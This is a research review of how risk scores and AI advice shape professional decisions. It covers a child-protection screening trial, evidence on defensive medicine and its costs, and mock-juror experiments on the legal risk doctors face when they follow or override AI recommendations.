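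Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving an injury. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A combined index of six types of hospital visit, including injuries and substance exposure, was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, a difference that just met the standard.

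Teams achieved this while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 30%. They also did not follow the scores mechanically. Without the score, teams were no more likely to investigate high-scoring families than low-scoring ones, and seeing the score barely changed that.

Using the score changed which families teams chose among those with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had used the score, compared with 6% otherwise. When teams used the score, the children whose reports they closed also had fewer signs of harm in later hospital records. Their notes mentioned siblings and custody more often and contained more words about time, such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could think about what had changed since the last report.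 Word counts are only indirect evidence of how people think, but this explanation fits their finding that the benefits were concentrated in complex cases.

A team trying to protect itself would be expected to investigate more high-scoring families, or more families overall. Neither happened, which is the best evidence so far that staff can use a score without deferring to it to protect themselves. The evidence is not conclusive, because limits on money and staff may have kept the total down, and the law dictates some decisions whatever the score. Small shifts are also easy to misjudge. In an earlier draft, Grimon and Mills reported that access to the tool slightly weakened the link between scores and investigations. The effect disappeared when they excluded 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow teams that never consulted the tool.

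The estimated 21% fall in injuries is surprisingly large, given that the county carried out no more investigations and offered no more services. Nearly all of it would have to come from better choices about whom to visit. Grimon and Mills calculate that this is possible, but they found no clear change in foster care placements or later reports, partly because the trial was too small to detect one. The estimate is promising, but the study needs to be repeated.

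### Workers with the tool against the tool alone

If the tool predicts harm well, a team that doesn't follow it might be wasting good advice. Grimon and Mills could not test this directly, because state law requires some investigations regardless of the score. Instead, they estimated what would have happened if the tool had made every decision.

They took the children whose teams had no score, ranked them by the score the tool would have given, and imagined investigating the top 30%. This divided the children into four groups.

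| | Tool would investigate | Tool would close |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the harm in the child's hospital records | Assume that the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Team closed | Subtract an assumed benefit of a visit from the recorded harm | Use the harm in the child's hospital records |

Both assumptions favour the tool. Its results get no worse when it would have left a child unvisited whom the team had visited, and any extra visit it would have added can only help. Nobody knows how much a visit helps, so Grimon and Mills repeated the calculation with a range of values.

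Even compared with this best case, children did better on average when workers had the tool, provided that a visit reduces harm by less than one standard deviation. For larger reductions, the two approaches did about equally well. One standard deviation is a generous limit, because children who entered foster care during the trial differed from the other children by only about half a standard deviation. The advantage of workers with the tool was not statistically significant, so the estimate does not prove that they did better than the tool alone, but it does make it unlikely that using their own judgment made outcomes much worse. A tool that used the current allegation might do better than this one, which relied on family history.

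Grimon and Mills also considered a rule like Allegheny's, which would require an investigation for the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams had closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score and 0.1 when they could. Teams that saw the score had apparently already found many of the children whom the rule would have caught. This estimate is also imprecise, but it suggests that such a rule may add less once staff use the advice well.

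### Why the studies point in different directions

The four field studies measured different decisions, and staff did not all see the score at the same moment.

| Study | When staff saw the score | Effect at low scores | Effect at high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman | After the team's first decision | No increase in investigations | Slightly more investigations |
| Grimon and Mills | During the discussion | No overall change in investigations | No overall change in investigations |
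| Haim and Vaithianathan | During morning sessions | Fewer investigations | No clear change |
| Baron and colleagues | Alongside the case records | Little change | More foster care placements and services |

It probably matters when a team sees the score. A Douglas County team had already discussed the case and reached a decision before it opened the score, and the transcripts suggest that people who have already decided look for reasons to dismiss a number they don't like. A team that hears the score before deciding can use it to choose what to discuss. That could improve its decisions without leading it to investigate more high-scoring families, as seems to have happened in the larger Colorado county.

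The effect of a score also depends on the decision it informs. A supervisor who looks more closely at a case can act on what she finds, so a high score in Northampton County could lead to more foster care even if no one treats the score as a reason to remove a child. A screening team has only the caller's account and a short discussion to go on. If the family already has an open case or was recently investigated, even a very high score may be a poor reason to send another investigator.

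Fear of blame could explain part of the pattern, but only if staff in Douglas County worried about scrutiny for closing high-scoring reports while those in the western county felt protected by a low score. Learning from the score could produce either result, depending on which mistakes staff had been making before. Some of the differences may also be noise, since the effects on screening were small and the western county's morning and afternoon teams handled different mixes of reports.

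Douglas County could have separated fear from learning by having managers review closed high-scoring reports for only some teams, chosen at random.

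## How much of medicine is defensive, and how is it measured?

In one American survey, 93% of doctors in high-risk specialties said they had practised defensively, yet the threat of a lawsuit seems to add only about 5% to the cost of hospital care. Both can be true because a doctor who orders one needless scan a month is practising defensively but adds little to costs. Medicine is a useful comparison for child protection because some American patients can sue while others in similar circumstances cannot, so researchers can see what doctors do when one source of blame is removed. This research gives a baseline for how much fear of blame changes professional decisions, though most of it does not involve risk tools.

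### Extra care and refused care

Suppose a neurosurgeon takes a careful history from a man with back pain, examines him and finds no sign of anything surgery could fix. If she orders an MRI anyway, in case a lawyer later asks why she didn't, that is assurance behaviour. The example comes from *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of American neurosurgeons in which 72% said they ordered imaging solely for defensive purposes.

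The same surgeon would be practising avoidance behaviour if she stopped treating emergency head injuries because many of those patients do badly whatever she does. *Defensive medicine among neurosurgeons in the Netherlands* describes an extreme case from Chester County, Pennsylvania. A nearby hospital had too few neurotrauma surgeons, so ambulances drove patients an hour to another county, and at least two died on the way. The article attributes the shortage to the local legal climate.

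In the threshold model, the threat of a lawsuit can lead a doctor to order more scans and perform fewer operations. Fear of being sued over a missed diagnosis gives her more to lose from a false negative, so she tests patients at lower levels of risk. She also has more to lose from operating if she fears a lawsuit over a failed operation, so she operates less readily. The legal threat could therefore raise or lower total spending.

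Extra care seems to go with fewer claims. *Defensive Medicine*, a 2019 review, cites a study in which doctors who spent an average of $39,379 per hospital stay faced a 0.3% chance of a claim each year, compared with 1.5% for those who spent $19,725. The review concludes that assurance behaviour worked. But the doctors who spent more may also have harmed fewer patients, in which case some of their extra care was good care rather than defensive medicine.

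A defensive test isn't always worse for the patient. Kessler, in *The Medical Liability System*, imagines a $500 test with a 1% chance of giving the patient an extra year of life, or $50,000 per year of life. A patient whose insurance pays most of the $500 may want the test even if he would never pay the full price. Economists tend to call such a test defensive if the doctor orders it out of fear of liability and the benefit is too small to justify the cost. But the doctor may think the test is slightly better for the patient. She is then not deciding defensively in the same way as a hotline worker who orders a visit she believes is harmful.

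### What doctors say they do

The best-known survey took place in Pennsylvania in 2003. David Studdert of the Harvard School of Public Health and colleagues sent questionnaires to a random sample of 1,333 doctors in emergency medicine, general surgery, orthopaedic surgery, neurosurgery, obstetrics and gynaecology, and radiology. According to AuntMinnie's *JAMA study* (2005), 824 replied, and three quarters said they practised defensively "often". HealthDay's *Doctors' Legal Woes Changing U.S. Health Care* reports that 93% had done so at some point.

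Studdert and colleagues also asked doctors to describe their most recent defensive act. Among those who described one, the act was an extra CT scan, MRI or X-ray for 63% of emergency doctors, 58% of neurosurgeons, 55% of orthopaedic surgeons, 41% of general surgeons and 36% of radiologists. Many said they had feared missing cancer or appendicitis. Some radiologists had sent women with ambiguous mammograms for surgical biopsies. Others responded by avoiding procedures. Of 155 radiologists, 30 had given up mammography or planned to, and 24 had given up interventional procedures or planned to.

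These answers probably exaggerate how defensive American doctors were in general, because Pennsylvania was in an insurance crisis. The price of the largest insurer's standard policy for a general surgeon had risen from $33,684 in 2000 to $72,518 in 2003, HealthDay reported, and several insurers had left the market. Patients had sued 88% of the respondents at least once, and 48% within the previous three years. Doctors who wanted limits on malpractice awards also had a reason to emphasise how lawsuits affected their work. The doctors who reported the most defensive practice were those who found their premiums crushing or doubted that their insurance would cover them, and they may have answered that way out of fear or just anger.

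A doctor may also remember worrying about a lawsuit when she ordered a scan, even though she would have ordered it anyway. Similarly, the German managers might have made some of their decisions with a "defensive component" even if they hadn't been worried about protecting themselves.

But surveys can also miss defensive practice. Few people like to admit that they put their own interests before a patient's, and doctors can keep a defensive habit after the fear that started it has gone. Studdert and colleagues warned that once enough doctors order low-value tests, courts may start to treat those tests as the standard of care. A young neurosurgeon who learned from her teachers to order an MRI for every sore back might truthfully answer that she never practises defensively. Social work students described something similar when they called defensive practice "part of the culture".

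Researchers get much smaller numbers when they judge individual orders instead of asking doctors whether they ever practise defensively. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* cites a study that classed 28% of doctors' orders, and 13% of costs, as at least partly defensive. The 2019 review divides what looks like the same 13% into 2.9% of inpatient costs that were purely defensive and 10.1% that were somewhat defensive. So for the same set of orders, the defensive share of costs changes more than fourfold depending on whether partly defensive orders count.

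### Heart patients and malpractice reform

Researchers can use changes in the law to study defensive medicine without asking doctors about their motives. If a state makes lawsuits less threatening, and doctors then provide less care without patients doing any worse, fear of liability was probably the reason for the care they stopped providing.

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, applied this test to elderly Americans with serious heart disease. They used records of everyone on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, who was treated in hospital for a new heart attack or new ischaemic heart disease (poor blood supply to the heart) in 1984, 1987 or 1990. During those years many states passed what Kessler and McClellan call direct reforms, which reduce the amount a court can award, for example by capping damages for pain and suffering.

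Kessler's later essay gives the unadjusted figures for heart attacks. Spending covers hospital care in the year after the attack, in 1991 dollars.

| States | Spending, 1984 | Spending, 1990 | Growth | Died within a year, 1984 | Died within a year, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct reform | $10,194 | $12,618 | 23.8% | 40.2% | 35.7% |
| Direct reform in 1985–87 | $11,304 | $13,186 | 16.6% | 39.5% | 35.3% |

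Survival improved by nearly the same amount in both groups of states, but spending grew more slowly where the law had changed. After Kessler and McClellan adjusted for differences in patients and state politics, spending on heart attacks grew 7% more in the states without reform. Across both illnesses, they estimated that reform reduced spending by 5% to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications.

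They also calculated that, where liability pressure was higher, hospitals spent more than $500,000 on extra care for each additional heart attack patient who survived a year. Even at the most favourable end of the margin of error, the figure was over $100,000. Kessler puts the cost of general progress in heart attack treatment over the same period at about $50,000 for each year of life saved.

States that pass malpractice reforms may differ from others in ways that also affect medical spending. To check whether this explained their results, Kessler and McClellan looked at laws that shorten the time a patient has to sue. Those laws should hardly matter for elderly heart patients, whose injuries are obvious straight away, and they had no noticeable effect. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the reforming states started out with higher spending and the other states might have been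 catching up for reasons unrelated to the law. The results also cover only elderly heart patients in the 1980s.

Later studies of state reforms have had mixed results, according to *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates*, a 2020 study of patients who had fainted. Some found that scanning differed between states with and without reform, but others found no difference in Medicare costs. The size and direction of the effect depended on how researchers measured legal risk.

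Doctors may fear lawsuits even if malpractice reforms have little effect on how they practice. A cap on damages mainly saves insurers money. Kessler points out that malpractice insurance covers a doctor's financial losses but not the damage to her reputation and self-esteem, or the time and unpleasantness of defending herself. She may therefore dread a lawsuit almost as much with a cap as without one. And if she follows national habits of practice, a new law in her state may not change them.

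### Patients who could not sue at all

The US Military Health System, which insures service members and their families, allowed a sharper test because some patients could not sue at all. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied the system over the years 2003 to 2013, when the right to sue depended on who the patient was and where treatment took place.

| Patient | Treated at a military hospital | Treated at a civilian hospital |
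|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Could not sue | Could sue |
| Not on active duty, such as a service member's spouse | Could sue | Could sue |

Military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways besides liability, so comparing active-duty patients in the two settings would not isolate the effect of immunity. The other patients can sue in both settings, so the difference between settings for them shows how much the setting matters apart from immunity. Any further difference for active-duty patients is the estimated effect of immunity.

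Frakes and Gruber looked separately at urgent conditions, where patients have less choice about when to go to hospital. In their simplest comparison, patients who were not on active duty received care that was about 3% less intensive in military hospitals than in civilian ones. For active-duty patients, it was about 6% less intensive. Immunity therefore accounts for the difference of about 3 points.

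The estimated reduction for inpatients as a whole was about 5%, and most of it seems to have come from less assurance behaviour. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), patients who could not sue had 22% less diagnostic testing, which includes scans, X-rays and endoscopies.

The active-duty patients who end up in civilian hospitals may be unusual, so Frakes and Gruber also studied what happened when 15 base hospitals closed during the period. After a closure, patients who lived nearby became 23% less likely to have their inpatient care in a military hospital. The care of active-duty patients became 3% to 4% more intensive relative to that of other patients in the area, as we would expect if their doctors had begun to worry about lawsuits. The results held when Frakes and Gruber left out any one of the closures.

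That increase is surprisingly big, because a closure moved only about 13 in every 100 active-duty patients out of military hospitals, and a 5% effect on those 13 would raise the average by less than 1%. Either liability has a bigger effect than the headline 5%, or the closures also changed active-duty patients' care in some other way. The other estimates range from about 2% to 4% for urgent conditions and from about 4% to 13% when the sample includes children and people over 60. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive", and 5% is best read as a rough figure.

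Patients who could not sue did no worse on any outcome that Frakes and Gruber could measure, including deaths, unplanned readmissions and safety incidents. But this was a healthy population, in which fewer than 1 in 100 inpatients died within a year. A cancer missed because a doctor did not order a scan might also take more than a year to kill the patient. NBER describes the evidence on outcomes as "not dispositive".

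Civilian doctors could react more or less strongly than military ones. Military doctors are more often salaried, and salaried doctors don't earn more by ordering more tests. Military doctors on base also treat patients who can sue, and if they treat everyone the same way, the comparison will miss some defensive care. Frakes and Gruber conclude that fear of litigation is "a key determinant of medical treatment patterns in the U.S." That sounds stronger than their description of the effect on national spending as "limited" in the MedicalResearch.com interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*. "Limited" fits a 5% effect better, though a 22% cut in testing is not small for the patients who would have been tested.

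### When fear of a lawsuit means less treatment

Frakes and Gruber (2020), in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, found that doctors in the same military system performed more caesareans when they were immune from lawsuits, and that mothers and babies did no measurably worse. They compared different births to the same mother and again used hospital closures. The result is the reverse of what we would expect if obstetricians were performing caesareans to avoid lawsuits over difficult births, which would be a form of assurance behaviour.

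One possible explanation is that a caesarean can also go wrong, so the prospect of a lawsuit discourages some that doctors would otherwise choose. There is similar evidence from shoulder injuries. *State medical malpractice laws and utilization of surgical treatment* (2021) compared patients with torn rotator cuffs or broken upper arms across American states. Surgery was more common where the law favoured doctors, by 1 to 9 percentage points depending on the rule and the injury. The evidence was weaker for fractures.

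Part of the shoulder study uses comparative negligence, a rule that divides blame when the injured person was also at fault, as a sign of greater pressure on doctors. Kessler says the rule has no bearing on malpractice cases because patients are never at fault in the relevant sense, which makes the measure questionable. The results for caps on damages are unaffected.

Neither study establishes whether patients needed the operations that legal pressure discouraged. Doctors may have protected themselves by withholding necessary surgery, or the threat of lawsuits may have prevented unnecessary surgery. Either way, total spending understates doctors' response to legal pressure, because savings from avoided surgery offset spending on extra tests.

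### The national bill

The most cited estimate for the United States comes from Mello, Chandra and colleagues (2010), in *National Costs Of The Medical Liability System*. They estimated that the system cost $55.6 billion a year in 2008 dollars, or 2.4% of health spending, including compensation, lawyers' fees, other administrative expenses and defensive medicine. Defensive medicine accounted for $45.6 billion and malpractice payments for $5.72 billion, according to California Healthline's *Medical Malpractice Tab Now Greater Than $55B Annually, Study Finds*. On those figures, defensive medicine cost about eight times as much as malpractice payments, but only about 2% of health spending.

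Although Studdert was a co-author, Michelle Mello's team did not base its estimate on surveys like his. Mello told the health policy writer Paduda (2010) that asking doctors how often they order extra care because of liability had "two major shortcomings". The team extrapolated instead, and McKnight's quotes its warning that the defensive medicine figures in particular rested on "substantial assumptions". Norman (2010) noted in *Medical Liability Costs Estimated at $55.6 Billion Annually* that the total was much lower than the estimates Republicans were using to argue for limits on lawsuits.

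Published estimates of the annual cost of defensive medicine range from $46 billion to $300 billion, but most fall between $50 billion and $65 billion, according to the 2019 review. The review traces the claim that defensive medicine accounts for a quarter of health spending to high estimates of all waste in American medicine, of which defensive practice is only one part.

Some of the variation comes from careless quotation. The 2019 review gives Mello's figure for defensive medicine as $55 billion, which is roughly the total for the whole liability system, and the neurosurgeons' survey treats the same total as the cost of unnecessary tests. *Does Defensive Medicine Change the Behaviors of Vascular Surgeons?* says that defensive medicine adds 5% to 9% to the cost of American medical care. Kessler and McClellan found that range for elderly heart patients, and their study does not show that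 it holds for other patients. The same article reports that an Italian parliamentary inquiry put the cost at 10.5% of public and 14% of private health spending, several times Mello's share for the United States.

More fundamentally, the estimates vary because researchers measure different things. Surveys count doctors who admit to any defensive act, audits of orders count care with some defensive motive, and studies of legal change count only care that disappears when liability falls. If a doctor orders a scan mainly to check for appendicitis and slightly for fear of a lawsuit, an audit would count it, but a study of a cap on damages might not, because the doctor might order the scan anyway.

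### Fear without lawsuits

Even in the military study, doctors were not entirely free of blame. An active-duty patient who could not sue could still complain, and a doctor who missed the patient's cancer would still have to live with it. The loss aversion in McLaughlin and Spiess's model would also operate in a country without malpractice lawsuits. In England, Haringey's director of children's services lost her job because a minister intervened, without first being sued.

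The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor guide to how frightened doctors are. In the Netherlands, the number of liability claims fell between 2007 and 2021, but their total cost rose from about €9 million to €41 million, according to *Trends and Developments in Medical Liability Claims in The Netherlands*. Accepted claims cost an average of €56,838 each, far below the average American payment of $353,473 in 2009–14. Almost half of the Dutch claims were rejected, but the doctors in those cases had still spent months answering an accusation.

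Many definitions of defensive medicine cover only fear of litigation. The definition in the Dutch neurosurgeons' survey, for example, refers only to fear of lawsuits, so it would exclude a doctor who orders a scan because she fears a complaint to her regulator. Frakes and Gruber's comparison would not pick up her scan either, because she would order it whether or not the patient could sue. Their 5% measures what the threat of lawsuits adds to the effect of doctors' other fears.

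## Is a doctor safer in court following the tool or overriding it?

A doctor whose patient comes to harm is probably safer in court if she followed a tool's advice than if she overrode it, at least when the tool recommended standard treatment. The evidence comes from experiments in which people judged imaginary doctors, because courts have decided hardly any cases about such tools. Most of the experiments involve artificial intelligence (AI) systems that recommend a dose or flag a scan, rather than tools that give a risk score, but the doctor's problem is much the same. She must accept or override the output, and she may have to defend her choice later.

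### What a patient has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a patient must show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she breached it and that the breach caused his injury. A dispute about a tool would usually be about breach, which depends on whether she met the standard of care. That standard is roughly what a competent doctor in her specialty would have done in the circumstances, so a doctor can make the wrong choice without being negligent.

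Countries differ in who makes this judgment. American courts often leave it to lay jurors, who hear experts hired by each side. German judges appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026).

English judges rely on two older cases, which Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because the hospital had used neither relaxant drugs nor restraint. He lost his claim because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted that practice. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the opinion must have a logical basis, so doctors cannot defend a practice merely by showing that many of them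 follow it.

Judges also weigh the risk of harm against the burden of preventing it. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula under which a person should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. English courts don't apply the formula directly, but it shows how negligence law relates to the threshold model. Suppose a test has a burden of 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 10. Under the formula, the doctor should order the test when the risk is above 10%, which is also the threshold for a hotline worker who considers only society's interests. If courts always applied the formula correctly, a doctor could skip the test for a patient at 6% without being found negligent. She has a reason to be defensive only if she expects the court to misjudge the risk, perhaps because it knows that the patient was harmed.

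### The argument for using AI only as confirmation

In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that negligence law gives doctors little reason to act on a tool's more original advice. They imagined a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses an AI system to recommend a dose of chemotherapy. The system may recommend the standard dose or an unusual one, its advice may be right or wrong, and the doctor may accept or reject it. That makes eight scenarios. In four of them the patient gets the right dose and has no injury to sue over. These are the other four:

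| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | Probable result when the patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | Standard | Not liable |
| Standard dose | Rejects | Nonstandard | Liable |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepts | Nonstandard | Liable |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejects | Standard | Not liable |

A doctor is safe if she gives the standard dose, even if she ignored good advice from the AI to do something else, but she risks liability if she gives an unusual dose, even if the AI recommended it. MedTech Dive reported at the time that Price and colleagues therefore saw an incentive for doctors to use AI only to confirm their decisions. Patients could then lose the benefit of any advice that improves on current practice.

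On this account, overriding the AI carries no legal penalty in itself. A doctor who rejects its advice to give standard care risks liability, but she would run the same risk if the hospital had never bought the AI. Fear of a lawsuit could even make her override the AI against her own judgment. If it recommends an unusual dose that she believes is better for the patient, and she gives the standard dose anyway, her decision is defensive.

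Price and colleagues expected courts first to accept an AI recommendation as a defence for a doctor who departed from standard care. Much later, courts might hold doctors liable for rejecting such a recommendation, according to HealthExec's *How to avoid malpractice suits stemming from AI utilization*. That second change may be slow, because many American courts protect a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority of her profession, even if that practice is old-fashioned. In October 2025 Gerke told Medical Economics that AI was not yet part of the standard of care but might soon be.

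### Mock jurors and the chemotherapy dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the argument in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and gave each person one of four versions of the ovarian cancer case. The AI recommended either a standard 900 mg of the drug every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means less risk of liability.

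The researchers set out four models of how jurors might think. Jurors who want doctors to follow the AI would prefer the two doctors who accepted its advice. Jurors who care only about standard care, as in the table above, would prefer the two who gave the standard dose. Jurors who care about both would rate the doctor who accepted standard advice highest and the one who rejected it lowest. Jurors who defer to the doctor would rate all four decisions about the same.

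Tacconelli and colleagues, including Nielsen, Tobia and Stremitzer, repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany. They collected the responses in 2023 and 2024 and published the results in September 2026. After excluding people who did not finish the survey or who failed attention checks, they analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors took the role of a medical expert instead of a juror.

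| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

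Both groups of Americans gave ratings that fit the model in which jurors care about both the AI's advice and standard care. Rejecting the AI's advice clearly lowered the doctor's rating when the AI recommended the standard dose, and did not make her safer when it recommended an unusual one. In the unusual case, participants in 2020 rated her slightly lower for rejecting the advice, and the small difference in 2023 could have been chance.

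Two of the four imaginary doctors gave a nonstandard dose, one on the AI's advice and one against it. In 2020 the first scored 1.22 points higher. The gap was the same between the two who gave the standard dose, again in favour of the one who agreed with the AI. Giving the standard dose was itself worth only 0.68 points. For these participants, agreeing with the AI helped a doctor more than following custom, which is very different from what Price and colleagues thought a court would do.

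In 2023 the same comparison gave 0.42 points for agreeing with the AI and 0.29 for giving the standard dose. The pattern held up over time, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the penalty was only about a third as large as in the 2020 study. Americans may have come to trust AI less. The difference could also come from the samples, since each study excluded a large share of the people it recruited. The 2020 exclusions were also uneven, leaving 311 and 284 people in the two groups that read about a doctor rejecting advice, and 401 and 360 in the other two. Tobia and colleagues found similar results when they included the excluded participants.

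The German results are less clear. German adults cared more about whether the doctor gave standard care than about whether the doctor followed the AI. German doctors leaned towards following the AI, and rated a doctor who accepted unusual advice as highly as one who accepted standard advice. Tacconelli and colleagues say that the model combining both factors describes the German doctors best. But that model predicts a statistical interaction between the advice and the decision, which was not significant among the doctors. A simple preference for following the AI would also explain much of their answers, and 248 people are too few to tell the two explanations apart. The doctors were also more lenient in general, rating decisions 0.67 points higher than the American public did.

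The researchers concluded that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. That is good news for a doctor who agrees with the AI's unusual advice. But a doctor who thinks the AI's standard advice is wrong for her patient would take a legal risk by acting on what she knows instead, which is more worrying for the patient.

### When the AI flags a scan and the radiologist doesn't

Because the chemotherapy studies had no version in which the doctor worked without AI, they cannot show whether agreeing with the AI protects a doctor or disagreeing with it exposes her to liability. A radiology experiment published in 2025 by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues included a version without AI. They asked 1,334 people to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist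 misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient in each version.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

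Contradicting a correct flag clearly hurt the radiologist's defense. Agreeing with a mistaken all-clear did not clearly help it, unless jurors also learned how rarely the AI's all-clears were wrong. In the brain bleed case, at least, an AI system with no published error rates made overriding it legally riskier but gave her no protection for agreeing with it. A radiologist worried only about lawsuits would then follow the AI's flags but have little reason to relax when it found nothing.

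The experiment found a much smaller penalty than the one in the threshold example. The chance of losing rose by about 30%, while a high rating in the example quadrupled the blame for a missed harm. A 30% rise there would take ordinary blame from 10 units to 13 and lower the threshold from 5% to about 4.3%. The experiment may understate the real effect because it starts with a lawsuit already under way. A flag in the file might also make a patient more likely to sue, or a hospital more willing to settle.

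Bernstein told Brown University that people often think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", which would explain why hearing about its errors made jurors more forgiving. Jurors may also have treated the AI's result as evidence of how visible the bleed was, which is different from deferring to the AI. If software could find the bleed, it was presumably visible, and missing it looks careless. If software that is nearly always right also missed it, the bleed was probably hard to see.

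The jurors' response to the 50% figure is harder to defend. If half of an AI system's flags are false alarms, a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed before the radiologist has looked at it, which is an excellent reason to look carefully. Yet the figure cut the share of jurors siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. In the cancer case the share fell only from 78.7% to 73.1%, a difference that could easily be chance with roughly 136 people in each group.

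In March 2026 the same team reported a follow-up in *Nature Health* that tested whether it matters when the radiologist sees the AI's result. The imaginary patient was a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke, whose doctors wanted to rule out a brain bleed before giving a clot-dissolving drug that would make a bleed worse. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, the radiologist disagreed, and the drug caused irreversible brain damage. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag, and in the other she read it before seeing the flag and again afterward.

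Among people who heard about a single reading, 74.7% (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) of those who heard about two readings, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The second figure is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when the radiologist had no AI. Deciding before seeing the AI's result seems to have removed most of the penalty for the radiologist, perhaps because it showed that she had done her own work and taken the flag seriously. Douglas County's screening teams likewise decide on a report before opening the score.

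The experiment did not test whether two readings catch more bleeds, and it did not include a case that the AI missed. Two readings also take more of the radiologist's time. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks the usual incentives push radiologists to agree with the AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Baird said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, adding that this pressure to agree causes patients anxiety and needless follow-up tests.

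### Needless caution never goes on trial

Baird worries about the radiologist who accepts a flag she thinks is false and orders another scan. No participant in these experiments judged such a case. Every case ended in serious harm, and in the radiology cases the harm always came from a missed finding. That is realistic, since few patients sue over an extra scan that finds nothing, but the experiments therefore measure the penalty for only one kind of mistake.

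Fixing the outcome also leaves out the likelihood of harm, and Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on this as well as on how a jury would react. Suppose she thinks the AI's standard advice has a 20% chance of harming a patient and her own plan has a 10% chance. Suppose also that if the patient were harmed, a jury would find against her 40% of the time if she had accepted the advice and 60% of the time if she had rejected it. If every harmed patient sued, her chance of losing a case would be 8% if she accepted the advice and 6% if she rejected it. Overriding the AI would then be safer for her as well as for the patient. As in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the incentive to agree with the tool matters most when she has only a slight preference for doing something else.

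A real trial would also differ from an online survey because jurors would hear experts argue about whether a careful doctor should have trusted this system, and would have to agree with one another. The German doctors came from four university hospitals and were not necessarily the kind of doctors courts appoint as experts. The ratings also don't show how a jury would decide a case. Even the least popular decision averaged 4.74, which is above the middle of the scale, so the average American respondent in 2023 leaned towards calling it reasonable.

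We also can't infer what doctors do from jurors' ratings, because doctors act on what they expect from a court and may never have heard of this research. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about disagreeing with a tool that predicts suicide. But one psychiatrist said that if a psychiatrist trusts the tool and the patient dies, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Surveys suggest this view is common. In *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), 66.0% of the American public and 57.3% of doctors said that doctors should be responsible for errors in care delivered with AI. Doctors who expect blame either way have less reason to follow the tool for protection.

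### Who answers for the decision

Real cases could settle some of these questions, but there are very few. Tacconelli and colleagues said they ran their experiment partly because of the shortage of negligence cases involving medical AI. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a case that lawyers watch, a Louisiana court considered whether a medical device maker could use its authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to block injury claims. The case did not directly involve AI, but many AI products reach the market by the same route, according to Medical Economics.

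Most disputes also end before a judge rules. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, resolved a record 84% of clinical claims in 2025–26 without formal legal proceedings. Hospitals and insurers could therefore resolve many claims about AI before any court decides whether the doctor should have followed it.

In the United States, doctors are for now mainly responsible for AI-assisted decisions. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) explains that malpractice law holds doctors accountable whether or not they used AI, and that no federal statute divides responsibility between them and an AI system. Hospitals can share liability, for example if they fail to vet a tool properly, while software companies usually face little. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the radiology experiments, told the journal that this leaves practitioners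 "holding the bag".

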